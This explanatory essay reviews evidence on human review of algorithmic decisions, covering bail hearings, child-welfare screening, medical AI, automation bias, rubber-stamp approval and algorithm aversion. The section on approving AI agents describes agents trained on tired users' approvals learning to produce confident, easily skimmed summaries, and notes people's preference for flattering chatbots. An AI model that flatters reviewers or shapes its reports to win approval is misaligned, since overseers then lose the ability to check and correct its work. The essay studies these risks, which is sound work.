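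In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, researchers showed court officials a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in half of bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge was not shown them, and in about 25% when the judge was. Showing the recommendations did not make the decisions more accurate.

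Randomisation lets researchers measure the difference in errors with and without the PSA, without extrapolating the missing outcomes or knowing either error rate. Suppose the judge sees the PSA for 1,000 randomly chosen people and doesn't see it for another 1,000. About the same number in each group would behave well if released without paying bail, though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 600 well-behaved people without bail when not shown the PSA, and 580 when shown it, the PSA has led to about 20 more people facing bail unnecessarily.

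The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had, given the data. This range was enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, as would Llama 3, an open language model they asked to decide the cases. The published version by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) has the same conclusions.

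How much this matters depends on how bad one error is compared with the other. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA if imposing unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then failed to appear. For new violent crime, it favoured the judge even if unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit one. The evidence did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

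The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk, after removing differences in strictness. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations as given, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still give bad advice if its designers set the threshold for detention too low.

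The Dane County tool, the PSA, may not have ranked people well either. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. In the final results, 28% of defendants were arrested for new crimes when officials saw the PSA and 27% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also estimates that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested. If so, even a perfect risk score could have done little good there.

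Judges also have reasons to follow or ignore an algorithm that are unrelated to accuracy. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

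Overrides can make a system more or less fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, following a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often departed from it.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

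The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

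Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in a family that the county left alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore used scores recalculated with the correct inputs as their benchmark. Their comparison shows that staff resisted the faulty scores, but not that children were safer as a result, because even a correct score can be a poor guide to a particular family.

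The staff had a much easier task than the bail judges. They only had to notice when a score didn't fit the call they had heard and the records they could see, while the judges had to predict better than a working algorithm. A fully automated system would have acted on every faulty score. The result is a good argument for having someone who can catch broken inputs, but it doesn't show that that person should override the algorithm when it is working properly.

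### Doctors with AI

Medical studies often test only whether AI helps doctors. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists read scans with and without AI. In the 23 studies they could pool, radiologists found 67% of cancers without AI and 79% with it. The share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged fell from 18% to 13%.

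This is a clear improvement in both kinds of error, but it only shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it. The review excluded comparisons with AI alone, so it doesn't show whether adding a radiologist improves on the AI. On average, about half the scans in a study showed cancer, far more than a screening clinic would see. Half of the studies also raised concerns about bias.

In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five written cases, based on real patients, either with GPT-4 or with only their usual reference sources. The doctors decided how to manage each patient, for example which tests or treatments to order. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

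GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. The margin of error ran from nine points in GPT-4's favour to seven points in the doctors' favour, so the trial can't rule out that the doctors improved the results or made them worse. Written cases also remove much of what a doctor might add, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. AI models have improved considerably since GPT-4, but the doctors' role in a written case hasn't changed.

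### Which overrides helped

The bail study gives the most detailed picture of good overrides, because the better and worse judges were alike in many ways. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so whatever else they were considering must have helped. The worse judges fell short of their model, which means they would have made better decisions if they had stuck to their usual response to those facts and ignored everything else they knew about the defendant.

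In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and their decisions relied too heavily on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing about an unrelated case in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges cut their release rate by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), while the better judges showed no such drop.

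Most useful overrides therefore require information the machine lacks, but having that information isn't enough. The professor's broken leg and his tired face were both missing from the formula. A reviewer also needs to know whether the extra fact predicts anything, and people are bad at judging this from memory. An office could require reviewers to write down the fact behind each override, then check which kinds of fact led to better decisions.

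How much of the extra information reaches the reviewer also matters. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about what a judge might learn from a proper conversation. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, in which AI predictions didn't help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

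Letting only the best reviewers override the algorithm is difficult because they are hard to identify in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict which judges did well, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Performance did persist, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of a judge's cases after allowing for chance. But judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was too few to measure most judges' performance reliably. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also cautions that 62 judges is a small sample for learning what good ones do differently.

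## Why review turns into a formality

A reviewer may be able to spot a wrong decision and still approve it. Working conditions often explain this better than laziness does. The reviewer sees the machine's answer first, that answer is usually right, the queue is long, and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Over the years, she may also lose the skill she needs to disagree.

### Automation bias

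Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. A caseworker makes the first kind when she approves a refusal marked "voluntary quit" even though the employer's layoff letter is in the same file. She makes the second when two employers' records contradict each other and she doesn't check them because the software didn't flag the conflict.

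Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 flight-simulator study of errors of commission. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

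Some reviewers never look at the contradictory evidence, while others see it and defer to the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues give an example of deference from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The crews had followed the system's threat classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong. Putting the layoff letter at the top of the screen would help a caseworker who wouldn't otherwise have opened it, but it would do little for one who has read it and still assumes the computer is right.

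Experience and training offer only limited protection against automation bias. In a 2023 study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends an action, such as "refuse", than when it only helps with the analysis, for example by noting that the employer reports a resignation and the claimant reports a layoff.

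### When errors are rare

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Rare errors are also harder to catch when people examine one case at a time. People who nearly always answer "nothing there" start giving that answer sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

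This complicates the assumption in the earlier claims-office example that the reviewer's catch rate would stay the same when the software improved. She would probably catch a smaller share of the better software's errors. She would probably also make fewer wrong overrides, since someone who expects the machine to be right changes less. If this continues, she will eventually change nothing, and the office will be paying for a review that corrects no errors.

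### Seconds per decision

Even an alert reviewer needs time to read. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about prioritizing some answers, such as those with borderline marks. These were small workshops for designing better screens, so they don't show how many errors people miss at that speed.

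ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes how the American health insurer denied claims. A program compared the test or procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others. According to internal documents that PropPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

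Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said the program sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests and reviewed the claims after patients had received treatment. With these points Cigna defends the rule the program applied, but they don't show that a doctor considered each case. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors can't have been reading patients' files, so their review was a formality even when the denial was correct.

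The evidence on military targeting is more disputed. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and sources said this was mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

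The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers agree that the system exists, but the claims about how long reviewers spent on each target and how much they relied on its output rest on the officers' accounts. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

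If the officers are right, automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person shows automation bias only if she could reasonably have checked the contradictory evidence. If commanders left analysts no time to do that, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system. Training the analysts to be more sceptical wouldn't have given them that time.

### The price of disagreeing

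Agreeing with a machine usually takes one click. Disagreeing may require a written explanation, a supervisor's approval and a conversation about why the queue is growing. Suppose a caseworker has eight hours to decide 60 claims, or eight minutes each, and the software gets six of them wrong. If every override takes another 20 minutes of paperwork, correcting all six takes two hours and leaves her 15 claims short of her target. Her manager will see the shortfall but may never learn about the errors.

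Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deferring to the machine becomes rational when productivity targets and managers who endorse the system make each check look like wasted time. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much each pressure contributes, but it explains why teaching people about their biases may achieve little if their targets stay the same.

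Sometimes the pressure to agree is explicit. STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) reported on a UnitedHealth subsidiary that used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need in rehabilitation. According to STAT, managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and wasn't used to decide coverage. Both accounts could be true, since employees can be formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm and still risk losing their jobs if they do.

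### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. But operators learned to deal with difficult cases by doing routine ones, so they now get less practice and still have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they learned doing the job by hand, which their successors won't have.

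*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect among doctors. Four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

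The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger and included fewer women. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have mattered. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The doctors may also have been busier, as the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

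A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either.

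Both results can be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once the software is gone. That would suggest a change in habits of attention more than a permanent loss of skill. But this isn't very reassuring about human review, because reviewers keep using the machine, as the Polish doctors did. The evidence is also still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

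### Green's case against oversight rules

If review fails this often, laws that require it may do harm. Green argues that they do, based on 41 laws, proposals and other documents about government algorithms.

He starts from the premise that governments consider a risky algorithm acceptable if a human oversees it. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

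Green's second premise is that people can't provide the protection these rules assume. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Officials with real discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful", and Green argues that the features they associate with it don't solve the problem. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and people who are supposed to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises.

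The third premise is that the rules reassure people anyway. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending. The court required written warnings about the program's flaws and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this contradictory because there is no reason to show judges a score that can't change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court needed evidence that judges would handle its errors well.

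He concludes that oversight rules help agencies adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise defend and leave front-line staff to take the blame. He would instead require agencies to publish evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed review work, and to win public approval, before using either.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that this criticism applies only to nominal review. Green anticipates that reply and claims that even "meaningful" review fails, but this is the weakest step in his argument. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of the algorithm's errors, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. In the later Dane County trial, the judge's bail decisions compared well with the algorithm's recommendations, which is further evidence against a general conclusion that people can't oversee algorithms effectively.

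However, the reply doesn't justify the laws, because a rule that leaves "meaningful" undefined gives an agency little reason to find out whether its reviewers catch errors. An agency that wants to claim its own review is effective has to produce evidence, which is most of what Green was asking for.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the current design of agents wears down the people who are supposed to oversee them. An agent keeps stopping to ask for permission, and after enough requests the user stops paying close attention to what she is approving. To judge a request properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the tools it used, which accumulate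 faster than she can read about them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the system on them, the next version will produce more such summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. There is evidence for parts of this loop, such as people preferring chatbots that flatter them, but they don't measure the whole loop in a working agent.

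One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a result to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from users' own reports and from studies of other kinds of automation.

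Written output is also hard to review. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a text can mislead by leaving out relevant evidence, even if every statement in it is true. A police officer might check an AI summary of a witness statement and find every sentence accurate. To find out what is missing, he would have to read the whole statement, which is the work the summary was meant to save him.

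Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers let agents do harmless things freely and require approval only for actions with serious consequences, so that each request is worth reading. They also suggest that the person who approves an agent's work shouldn't benefit from the approval. A software maintainer, who decides which changes enter a project, can often fill this role. In a July 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected malicious code, but we can't infer from one rejection how often maintainers let such code through.

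### Testing whether review is real

The easiest test is time per case. If nobody could read a file in under two minutes and the typical approval takes ten seconds, the review is a formality. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also checking whether reviewers spend longer on complicated cases. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of the decisions.

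The rate at which a reviewer overrides the software is informative only when compared with the software's error rate. An office can estimate that error rate by having independent staff thoroughly re-examine a random sample of cases. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer changes 1% of its decisions, she is catching at most a tenth of its errors. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases and she still changes 1%, at least half her overrides are mistakes. Under European and British guidance, very frequent agreement with the software is a sign that a decision is really automated. Green objects that calling for regular overrides doesn't make the overrides any better.

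The drills with planted errors mentioned earlier measure the catch rate directly, though the office has to remove the planted cases before they affect anyone. If a reviewer catches 18 out of 30, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so a single drill is weak evidence about one person. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto scans of real bags.

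Planted errors can be easier to find than the machine's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses each kind. Suppose she misses 5% of errors in easy cases and 35% in hard ones. If the office plants its errors evenly between the two, she will miss 20% of them. But if the machine makes 90% of its errors in hard cases, she will miss 32% of those errors, so the test with planted errors will understate how often she misses the machine's.

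The last test is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the machine's. Ghanem notes that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check on it. An office could hide the output in, say, one case in 20. If she disagrees with the machine in 12% of those cases but in only 1% of the others, seeing its answer is probably changing hers. She may be right to defer, so the office still has to find out who was correct when they disagreed. The hidden cases also give her regular practice at deciding without the machine.

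## Why people forgive human mistakes more readily

People who review a machine's decisions often trust it too much. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a person who performs no better. Researchers use the term for several attitudes that don't always occur together.

People can treat software and human decision-makers differently in several ways, and evidence for one of these attitudes is only weak evidence for the others. The woman whose benefit claim the software wrongly refused might have preferred a caseworker before anyone decided her claim. After the mistake, she might refuse to rely on the software again but give a caseworker who made the same mistake a second chance. She might accept errors in 5% of caseworkers' decisions but only 2% of the software's. She might also judge the refusal itself differently depending on who made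 it, though here she could easily be angrier with a caseworker, who might have disliked her, than with a program.

### Preferring a person in advance

The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch asked about 4,000 people online whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision about them involving a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* reports that 52.2% chose the algorithm overall. People split about evenly when the two were equally accurate, but when one had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% chose the more accurate.

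People were more likely to choose the human when they had less information. With no information about accuracy, 65% did so, perhaps because they assumed that algorithms make more mistakes. The choice also varied with the stakes, as 56% wanted a human to decide the traffic fine and 56% wanted the algorithm to decide who got the gift card. But the largest loss in the survey was a hypothetical fine of a few hundred dollars, so the results may not apply to decisions about prison or surgery.

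The preference for humans over machines can be stronger when people spend real money. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments, describes a trial in which a chatbot sold financial services by phone about as well as experienced staff. When customers learned beforehand that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. These customers said the bot knew less and showed less empathy, although its performance on the calls was no different. Across the experiments, the review found that people willingly take a machine's advice, sometimes too willingly, but resist handing it the whole decision.

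Some patients care more about whether a decision is checked than about who checks it. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The error rate and the presence of a second reader affected their rankings far more than whether a human or an AI decided, and it made almost no difference whether the second reader was human. Several people still commented that nobody should use AI for these decisions.

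### Losing faith after a mistake

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion test how people act after seeing an algorithm fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

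The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw how they turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

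The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about the business students, and 90% to 97% larger in two studies where they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both human and model predictions, 610 saw the model do better. Even those 610 were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison.

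Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four of those studies, while seeing a person's larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 if they had seen no results and 2.47 if they had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

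Pride might explain some of this, since participants in most of the studies were choosing between the model and themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore ran a version in which people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's. Seeing the model fail still made them less likely to bet on it, but they bet on it more often than people whose alternative was their own predictions. A caseworker may therefore be more resistant than her manager to software that would replace her judgement.

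Fifteen rounds of accurate feedback made people here less willing to use the better forecaster, which complicates Berger and colleagues' case for giving people feedback on an AI's performance.

The same team later found that people were more willing to use a model when they could make limited changes to its predictions (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*). The study asked 288 people to predict students' results in a maths test and told them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, 73% chose it.

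In another study, even a little control made people more willing to use the model. 47% chose it when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. A change of 2 percentiles does little to correct a prediction that is typically off by 17.5, so people probably didn't want control mainly to improve accuracy. Those who could move a prediction by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

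Participants who could adjust the model made better predictions overall, because more of them used it. Letting people overrule half the predictions by any amount was less reliable, and in one study it did not improve accuracy. The people in these studies knew the model was imperfect but hadn't watched it fail. In another study, people who could adjust the model in a first round were more tolerant of its errors and more likely to choose it again.

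An employer could allow small adjustments like these to win staff over to better software without inviting many harmful overrides. This would be harder in a benefit office, because a refusal is a yes-or-no decision that can't be adjusted by two points. Such a tight cap would also stop a reviewer from acting on an unusual fact like the professor's broken leg.

### How many errors people will accept

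A radiology department in Copenhagen introduced software to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and it misdiagnosed the first patient. The team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. They then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate would be acceptable for this task. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

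In earlier research, people disagreed with experts on this diagnosis in 10% to 14% of cases and the software was wrong in 13%, so the two were about equally accurate. The staff set an error limit for people close to people's actual error rate, but set the limit for AI at about half the software's error rate.

The informal poll included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have prompted them to give a different figure for AI. The published averages come from 44 people because Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

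A larger survey in Sweden also found that both physicians and the public wanted AI to be more accurate than humans, according to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults. Respondents compared AI with the current accuracy of healthcare in situations such as chest pain, and stated how often AI could acceptably miss or misjudge a case. For chest pain, many members of the public wanted AI to miss no cases, while physicians would accept a few misses.

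Only 45% of the physicians (about 225) and 31% of the other adults (about 155) replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. Demanding that an AI miss no cases also ignores false positives. Arvidsson points out that an AI could meet that demand by declaring everyone ill.

The Danish poll is much smaller, but it is better evidence of a double standard because it covered both people and AI. The Swedish respondents compared AI with what doctors achieve now, and someone who wants AI to miss fewer heart attacks than doctors do may want doctors to miss fewer as well.

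In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI used to support diagnosis must match the error rate of the best-performing dermatologist. Nearly all dermatologists would not meet that standard themselves. Whether machines should meet a stricter standard than people is a separate, moral question.

### Judging the same act

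César Hidalgo and his co-authors showed more than 6,000 Americans descriptions of events in which something went wrong. Half read about people's actions and half about identical actions by machines. In one scenario, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian. Hidalgo reports in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* that participants judged this more harmful and less moral if the car was driving itself. In another, an emergency system responds to a tsunami but fails to evacuate a town. Participants rated the action positively if a human had taken it and negatively if a machine had.

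But participants were slightly harder on people in scenarios about fairness. They thought it worse when a human songwriter's lyrics plagiarised lesser-known artists than when a robot's did. They also judged biased hiring and university admissions a little more harshly when a person was responsible. Similarly, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) cites a 2023 paper by Bigman and others which found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person.

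Hidalgo concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, which would explain both patterns. A driver who swerves is partly excused because she is trying to avoid a crash. A manager who rejects women may be doing it on purpose, which makes the result seem worse. A machine gets neither the excuse nor the extra blame. Still, participants may have filled in the stories differently for humans and machines, for example by assuming that a self-driving car should have seen the pedestrian sooner.

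People can also find an unfavourable decision easier to accept from a machine. Chao and Choi ran six experiments in which more than 2,500 participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their project, with a bonus or promotion at stake. When the decision went in their favour, they thought it fair whether it came from a manager or an AI. When it went against them, they thought it fairer if it came from the AI, because they saw AI as less emotional and more impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

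Experiments that Chugunova and Sele review suggest that people have weaker feelings about machines in general. People who delegated a task to an algorithm were less angry about a bad outcome, and enjoyed a good one less, than people who delegated it to a person. In another experiment, participants thought coercion by a computer was less unjust than the same coercion by a person, and they retaliated less.

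Feeling less anger about a wrong decision can also harm the person affected, who may be less likely to challenge it. Chao and Choi found that people were less inclined to question or appeal an unfavourable decision if an AI had made it. If benefit claimants react the same way, software that wrongly refuses claims could lead to fewer appeals than an equally inaccurate caseworker, and more of its errors would go uncorrected.

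### Five explanations

The oldest explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to be perfect and feel let down when they aren't. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interviews and similar research, found that some people thought diagnostic AI should work "flawlessly". In the larger of the two airline studies, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.

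But the same people were also far too optimistic about themselves. They expected to get about 17 states exactly right, and people actually got about 2. The average expectation for the model was about half as high in the groups that had seen its results, and people's average expectation for themselves was about half as high in the groups that had seen their own. Yet only the model's failures changed what people chose. Disappointment may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why people act on it when the model falls short and not when they do.

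The second possibility is that people forgive a person because they think the person will learn. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief is often reasonable because, as Lenskjold and colleagues note, approved medical AI in the United States is usually "locked", so it would read the same X-ray in the same way on day 100 as on day one. But in the study where all 206 participants saw both sets of predictions, the participants' own average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles over 15 practice cases to 28.6 afterwards. No one varied the belief experimentally, so it may not be what made people forgiving.

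Tariq and colleagues tested whether people are simply harder on whatever is unusual, in two experiments with 1,199 participants in total. In one, participants read that a college had used either an admissions officer or an algorithm for ten years, and that about 85% of colleges used and depended on the same method. They then learned that either an officer or an algorithm had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 applicants who later dropped out with poor results.

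| Share who still recommended the method that had failed | Person failed | Algorithm failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admissions, where people were the norm | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, where algorithms were the norm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeaker testing, where people were the norm | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeaker testing, where algorithms were the norm | 7% | 31% |

Making the algorithm the norm removed the preference for keeping people over algorithms in one experiment and reversed it in the other. It had less effect on how bad the mistake seemed. In the admissions experiment, participants rated the algorithm's failure 0.78 points worse than the officer's on a six-point scale when officers were the norm, and 0.31 points worse when algorithms were. Part of the effect may be sensible, since Tariq and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed that a method most colleges use must work fairly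 well and would be expensive to replace.

A fourth explanation, described by Chicago Booth, comes from Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 30 the other half. The person's average error is larger, at 15. But if displeasure grows with, say, the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3.2 units of displeasure each time and the person causes 2.7 on average, so someone who felt this way would choose the person.

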